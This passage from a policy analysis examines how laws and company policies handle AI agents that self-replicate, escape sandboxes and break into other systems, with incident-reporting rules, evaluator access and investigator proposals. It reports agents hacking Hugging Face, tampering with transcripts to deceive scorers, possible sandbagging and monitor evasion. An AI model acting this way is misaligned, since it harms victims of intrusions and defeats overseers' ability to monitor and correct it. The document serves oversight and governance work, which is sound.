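The main difference is that developers must report sooner, within 72 hours of having a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. New York's Department of Financial Services will enforce the law and can write detailed rules under it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). California's emergency office has no comparable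 power to widen the reporting duty.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition. It covered the "escape" of model weights and a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request. The event had to be demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be injured. Later changes brought New York into line with California, which makes compliance easier for companies, but they removed the wording that best fitted self-exfiltration.

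Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same 72-hour limit. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year. METR points out that the auditor will check whether a developer followed its required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law to fill the gaps. The federal government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

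### China and Singapore

China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses self-replication more directly than any of the American laws. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and issued version 2.0 a year later. It warns that future AI systems might acquire outside resources, replicate themselves and seek power, and version 2.0 makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. But the framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

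China's binding rules on AI mostly concern content and misuse. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), providers of generative AI services must "promptly" stop illegal output, fix the problem and inform the authorities. These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not a developer's internal research. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report relatively major incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. If an agent entered a company's systems, these reporting rules would most naturally apply to that company.

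Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework has no legal force either, but it is aimed at organisations that deploy agents, so it is more relevant to the bookkeeper's firm than the other instruments. It identifies unauthorised actions as a risk and recommends requiring human approval at important points, keeping a person accountable, and limiting the tools and data an agent can reach, which would also reduce the number of passwords available to it.

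### Whom the rules bind and what they cover

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Replication or unauthorised access | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market | Mentions self-replication in a recital | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Names self-replication, self-exfiltration and cyberattacks | 2 to 15 days; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration of weights |
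| California SB 53 | Developers using more than 10^26 operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million | Names evading control, autonomous cyberattacks and unauthorised access to weights, but not replication | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger |
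| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Nobody | Names self-replication and loss of control | None |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services in mainland China | Cover illegal content and misuse | Promptly |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators in China | Cover cybersecurity incidents in general | Within 4 hours for relatively major incidents, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
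| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody | Names unauthorised actions by agents | None |

The computing thresholds leave out the models that have copied themselves most convincingly. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 27 billion parameters, like the Qwen model that did best in Palisade's tests, would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold and 620 trillion to reach California's. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. The AI Office could still bring such a model under the EU rules, but California's emergency office has no similar discretion.

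The three American laws also bind developers but not operators, so if the bookkeeper's agent copied itself to a contractor's server, her firm would not have to report it under any of them. The EU code requires signatories to tell the businesses that use their models how to report incidents, but it does not require those businesses to report them.

### Would a break-in during a test have to be reported?

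Suppose an agent in a developer's internal test breaks into another company's computers and takes some private files, but nobody is injured. This is roughly what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also didn't cover a May incident in which AI agents hijacked a German website. Reuters later tied that incident to OpenAI.

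Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reached a similar but less certain conclusion about the Hugging Face case. Three of the four kinds of incident in California's law require far more actual harm than occurred, which leaves only deception. They thought it debatable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit" it, but they considered it arguable that this test fell outside the exclusion because it measured hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the law as excluding this kind of safety evaluation altogether, which overstates the exclusion. The hardest condition to meet was that the event demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

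Both the article and Snow's statement came before 26 August, when Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had tampered with their transcripts. This evidence makes the case for deception much stronger, even if the target was only an automated scorer. A developer could still reasonably argue either way about whether the attack made a billion-dollar disaster more likely, and under SB 53 the developer makes the first decision about whether to report.

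The New York and Illinois laws would probably lead to the same result next year, because they use the same definition. New York's regulator may be able to clarify the duty through its rules. China's AI-specific rules would not cover an internal test, and Singapore's framework does not require reports.

The EU's rules are the most likely to require an incident report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research before they go on the market. Some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. If all of them had used the unreleased internal model, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting. Recital 115 supports a wider reading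 of the Act, since it refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", but recitals are not legally binding.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is another weak point. It covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes some files may not fit any of these categories. The code closes this gap for its signatories by listing serious cybersecurity breaches separately, but a developer that has not signed could dispute that the duty applies to such a break-in.

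OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and went public the next day. An initial report under the code would have been due by 25 July, and a California report, if the law had required one, by 4 August. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, 高 reports. His complaint is fair about how little regulators knew, but it doesn't show that OpenAI missed a deadline.

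Anthropic had identified three break-ins by 24 July and published its account on 30 July. If the break-ins counted as serious breaches under the code, its initial report to the AI Office was due on 29 July. These reports are not normally public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic filed one.

None of these laws would have required the developer to tell the public. The victim may have separate reporting duties. For example, EU data protection law generally gives a company that loses control of personal data 72 hours to notify the regulator. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, so it could not have reported that.

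### Company policies on replication

Companies' safety policies could fill some of these gaps, and SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow theirs. Each policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches set capability thresholds. Companies revise these policies often, so the date of each version matters.

| Company | Original treatment of replication | Later treatment |
|---|---|---|
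| OpenAI | Threshold (December 2023): a model that could survive and replicate with minimal human instruction, or exfiltrate itself, posed a critical risk | Research topic with no threshold (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold (May 2024): a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware | Separate threshold dropped (February 2025) |
| Anthropic | Threshold (September 2023): early signs of autonomous replication triggered stronger safeguards | Replaced by a checkpoint that prompted further testing (October 2024) |

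OpenAI explained its change by saying that it sets a threshold only for a capability whose risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be immediate or irreversible. It listed autonomous replication among the topics that did not yet meet all of these criteria but deserved further study. It defined the topic narrowly, as replication that causes severe harm without relying on abilities OpenAI already tracks, such as hacking.

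Anthropic's checkpoint measured whether a model could do software tasks that take a person several hours. If a model reached it, Anthropic would do more evaluation and prepare safeguards faster, but the safeguards would not take effect automatically. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research. It has continued to study replication in other ways, and its October 2025 report on sabotage risks examined self-exfiltration as one route to serious harm.

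Google DeepMind also has thresholds for AI research. Its 2025 policies address models that reason about how to undermine human control, and the September version covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. These provisions would cover some replication, but not by an agent that copied itself because a user told it to, since it would not be undermining anyone's control.

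There is a reasonable case for these changes. An agent that can replicate despite serious defences must be good at hacking, so it should reach a hacking threshold first. Early replication tests were also crude, and a replication threshold is of little use if nobody can measure whether an agent has reached it.

The case for the changes was stronger when the companies made them than it is now. Palisade has since measured replication from start to finish, and the agents that succeeded needed only modest hacking skills because their targets were easy. A hacking threshold set for attacks on well-defended systems would not cover those agents. Critics also see a wider retreat. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

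Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, a model that became very good at replicating itself would not trigger stronger safeguards unless it also crossed another threshold, such as the one for hacking.

Dropping a threshold also has a legal effect in California. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risks, including a model evading control, but does not specify the thresholds. The attorney general can fine a company for breaking its framework, but not for failing to meet a commitment it has removed. To remove one, the company only has to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

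Vague wording can weaken the commitments that remain. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework sets no threshold for long-range autonomy or for replication.

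## What would governance need to add?

Most of the known incidents happened during developers' tests and training, where few legal rules apply and outsiders see only what the developer agrees to show them. Governments could set binding rules for that work and give investigators a legal right to the evidence when something goes wrong. Replicas with no traceable operator need a separate arrangement, because there is no company to inspect or sue. Some scientists and politicians would go further and ban AI agents that can self-replicate. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, since ordinary computer administration requires the same skills.

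### Rules for internal tests

OpenAI used its own standards to design, run and monitor the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the attack, and that talk of machines with a will of their own lets the company avoid responsibility.

The 2026 incidents suggest several precautions that a rule could require. Before a hacking test, the developer would try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, give each sandbox its own credentials, and check that every task has a permitted solution. During the test, someone with the authority to stop all the agents would monitor them live. If the agents did something unexpected, such as exchanging messages, staff would stop the test and restart it only once they understood why. OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI missed each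 precaution in at least one of the incidents.

The main objection to requiring sealed-off tests is that developers learn less from them about what an agent could do in the real world. A rule could still allow internet access if the developer recorded why the test needed it and watched the agents closely. AISI resumed most of its testing under tighter limits after its own incident, so stricter rules don't have to end this research.

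Someone outside the company would have to check that it follows the rules, as Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. Within days of OpenAI's admission, six members of the US House from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to an article on Representative Lieu's website. But an audit of the model alone would be too narrow. Anthropic's agents got online because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, which no test of the model would have revealed.

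### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing this late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, and an evaluator can't judge those from outside.

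The proposed remedy is an "embedded" evaluator with roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that evaluators first assess the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. Evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and have a clear way to escalate serious problems.

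Companies have begun to work with independent evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomed these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but complained that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

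One of the four is Apollo Research, which is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. Their access has limits, but Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let them describe those limits publicly. This concession is important because it helps readers judge how far to trust a favourable report.

Older arrangements gave evaluators much less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the report under review, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, but outsiders cannot tell whether a harsher review would have been published unchanged. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

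There is some evidence that deeper access is useful. METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outside researchers found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

Developers have good reason to hesitate, since each outsider with an employee's access adds a way for secrets to leak. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. GovAI responds that evaluators inside a company work under its security controls, which are stronger than those on remote access.

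A more basic weakness of the voluntary arrangements is that the developer can end them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore what they find. A law could require large developers to host an evaluator and prevent them from dismissing one without a regulator's consent. Otherwise, evaluators have to consider whether publishing unfavorable findings will lose them future access.

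### Investigators with a right to the evidence

OpenAI also decided what outsiders could examine after the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and closed it even to its own researchers. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking the company whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information, but companies don't have to answer such letters. Altman also declined an invitation to testify at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

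METR published a proposal for thorough investigations on 28 July, a month before the investigation at OpenAI appeared. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. The table compares the access METR asks for with the access investigators had at OpenAI.

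| Access METR asks for | What it would help establish | Access in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Whether the agent would do the same again, or something worse | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main internal model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | What the agents did and how their reasoning changed | About 30% of the relevant activity on the first two visits, and nearly all of it on the third |
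| Interviews with staff | Which safeguards were on | Staff answered questions, but OpenAI's handling of the attack was outside the remit |
| Automated searches of training data | How often similar behaviour occurred during training | Incidents during training were outside the remit |

For a deeper investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. That could reveal whether a particular set of tasks had taught the model to break rules. A full investigation might take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing a narrower report with the basic facts.

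None of this gives investigators a right to enter. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI therefore want a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. The new body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR, according to their article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only when clear triggers were met, examine only that incident, and keep some information confidential.

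The legal limits on the NTSB are also worth copying. It looks for the cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Staff at a company being sued, as OpenAI is, may speak more freely to an investigator whose report can't be used against their employer.

The comparison with aviation works less well at the start of an investigation. Everyone notices when an airliner crashes, but the break-in by one of Anthropic's agents in January 2026 went unnoticed for at least six months, even by Anthropic. Anyone investigating AI incidents would therefore depend on companies to look for them and report them. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office, describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would set a deadline of seven days for reporting an incident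 and a further 48 hours for notifying Congress.

The investigator could not examine every incident, since METR's Frontier Risk Report alone documented 44 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. One reasonable trigger for an investigation would be an agent breaking into someone else's system, whether or not anyone was hurt. That would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies that Anthropic's agents attacked, which California's reporting law probably does not cover.

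A developer can also destroy evidence far more easily than an airline can hide wreckage, so the law would have to require developers to keep the model as well as the transcripts. OpenAI says it encrypted the internal model, which suggests that an investigator with legal powers might still be able to run it.

A harder problem is that people may become unable to read the transcripts. A senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form people could not clearly interpret. He answered, "Minus 12 months," and said that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn wants developers to preserve people's ability to inspect a model's reasoning. If that ability is lost, investigators would still have records from the systems that an agent attacked.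 Hugging Face used such records to reconstruct the break-in.

Congress may not create such a body soon. In early 2025, RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* asked 24 US experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures, and the experts grew more sceptical with each of three rounds. The study concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The experts answered more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, so they might be less pessimistic now.

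### Replicas without an operator

Embedded evaluators and accident investigators both need a known developer, because nobody can question a replica's developer or operator without knowing whose it is. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a public record kept by an AI research organisation, already includes an October 2026 report of what may be agents searching historical newspapers in five archives, with the note "Model and operator unknown". Nothing suggests that these were replicas, and reading old newspapers is harmless, but a hostile agent could be just as hard to trace.

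The owner of an infected machine is poorly placed to find a replica. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, told the Senate hearing that many small and midsize US utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. Households have even less chance of finding one. Cloud hosts and internet providers are better placed, because they run many machines or see the traffic between them.

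A host's duties could start when it receives a credible warning. It would have a day to cut the suspected machine off from the network, save a copy of what was on it, and tell the customer. It would also give investigators a list of the other machines it had contacted. The host would need to save the copy before deleting the replica, because deletion may destroy the only evidence of who started it. Internet providers could have a similar duty to quarantine homes with infected devices and help the owners clean those devices.

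These duties should cover customers' rented machines as well as the host's own systems. After the Hugging Face attack, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, pointed to reports that OpenAI's agent had also compromised a customer's environment at the cloud company Modal Labs. Modal said its own infrastructure was not compromised. Both statements can be true, and a rule limited to the host's infrastructure would have left that customer to deal with the problem alone.

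Hosts might respond to such duties by monitoring all their customers, since a replica can look much like a customer who is legitimately running an open model. Requiring hosts to act only after a warning avoids most of this monitoring. The EU's Digital Services Act takes the same approach, and forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor customers. The drawback is that the host does nothing until somebody notices the replica.

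Copies on privately owned devices need a different solution, because no hosting company can switch them off. US courts have sometimes issued warrants that let the FBI delete malicious software from private computers without asking each owner first. In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had cleaned about 4,200 American machines this way. Congress could explicitly extend these warrants to replicas and require the FBI to tell owners afterwards. The proposed Kill Switch Act, which would allow federal authorities to halt AI models, would help most with models that run in a company's data centre, because an order to the developer would not stop a copy running on somebody's television box.

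Victims also need a source of compensation when there is no defendant to sue, because even strict liability requires one. Car insurance offers a precedent. The UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy, compensates people injured by untraced drivers. AI developers and large cloud hosts could finance a similar fund. If it paid 500 claims a year of $40,000 each, the amount the bookkeeper's contractor lost in the earlier example, it would need $20 million a year plus running costs.

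Careful companies would object to paying for careless ones. The fund could reduce this unfairness by recovering its money from any operator that investigators later identified. Making the owner of the hacked machine pay would be more unfair, because the owner usually had nothing to do with the agent.

### Response across borders

The chain of replicas in Palisade's experiment passed through four countries in less than three hours. A court order from one country would not have applied to the machines in the other three, and formal requests for evidence between countries often take months.

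In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel would help with an AI agent that is spreading copies of itself only if both governments had agreed beforehand what counts as an incident, who is on call at all hours, and what a warning contains. The sender could list the affected machines and ask the other government to isolate them, and would not have to reveal how its own models work.

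The channel could also keep a government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack and retaliating against the wrong country. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a series of crisis exercises, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack. About a week into the imagined crisis, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible. RAND found that working out who was behind the attack was key to shaping an international response. However, a government that had launched the attack on purpose would also blame a runaway agent, so the channel needs a way to share evidence that the other side can check.

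At the Senate hearing, Joni Ernst said of a slowdown in AI development, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego replied that China, which restricts the internet so severely, was unlikely to let rogue agents loose in its economy. His argument supports cooperation on incidents better than it supports a joint pause, because a government can fear rogue agents and still want to build the most powerful models first. There is a precedent for narrow agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Xi Jinping publicly agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

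If early cooperation failed, governments would have few good choices. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses to a rogue AI that has already spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI systems deployed against the rogue one. A single country could in principle attempt any of them quickly. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer's RAND study found none of them reliable, and each could itself do enormous damage.

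The study left out ordinary measures such as fixing software flaws and isolating infected machines, so it doesn't show that a spreading AI would be unstoppable. It does suggest that governments should put most of their effort into those measures while there are still few copies to remove.

### Should governments ban the capability itself?

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed limits that AI should never cross. The first limit listed in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), is on autonomous replication or improvement. According to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*, this means that AI must not be able to copy or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and help. According to the organisers' own announcement, *Scientists Call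 For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, Chinese officials who met the scientists were enthusiastic.

In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Its examples included self-replication without human authorisation. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and so far the United States and China have announced only a dialogue and an incident channel.

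Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, so that the government could step in before superintelligence existed. The magazine Reason objected in a November headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The same month, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

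The ability to self-replicate would be awkward to ban. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm asks its agent to install an open model on a new server and make sure it works. The agent moves the files, adds missing software and starts the model. If the agent itself runs on that model and also copies its scaffold, the same steps amount to self-replication. A developer could remove the ability only by making the agent bad at managing servers, which many customers want it to do. Developers could train agents to refuse to copy themselves without permission, but that would leave the capability in place.

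Read literally, the Beijing statement would also rule out models that people have already downloaded. The open models in the Fudan and Palisade experiments needed an instruction to copy themselves, but no further help. Even if a government banned new models like these, it could not recall the ones already downloaded.

A law could forbid unauthorized self-copying or break-ins by AI agents, or it could punish companies that fail to take precautions against them. The choice affects what an inspector has to prove.

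| What the law forbids | What an inspector has to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The capability | That no realistic set-up would let the model replicate | Covers useful administration skills, and failed tests prove little |
| The act | That an agent copied itself or broke in without permission, and whose agent it was | The harm has already happened, and nobody may notice it |
| Failure to safeguard | That required precautions were missing | A company can follow every rule and still have an incident |

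The absence of a capability is the hardest of these to verify. An agent that fails all of 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 3.6%. If a developer ran 10,000 such agents, as many as 360 might succeed. The tests would also have to detect a model that underperforms on purpose.

A forbidden act is easier to prove once somebody has found it, because a break-in leaves records on the victim's computers. Liu reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September, seeking a court order forbidding the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Heavy penalties could discourage companies from searching their own records. A developer might also train a model in a way that teaches it to misbehave only when it detects no monitoring.

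Missing safeguards are the easiest to verify, provided that inspectors can enter the building. For instance, an inspector could try to reach the internet from a random sample of sandboxes. If 5% of sandboxes had an unintended connection, checking 60 would find at least one about 95% of the time, without waiting for an agent to find it first. The list of precautions should include a duty to search for past incidents, and it would need regular updates as agents improved.

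This approach would not stop someone from secretly releasing replicas from a home computer, so governments would still need to ban the act. Tests of replication capability would be more useful for deciding which models need stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used replication thresholds this way before dropping or downgrading them, and a law could restore the thresholds.
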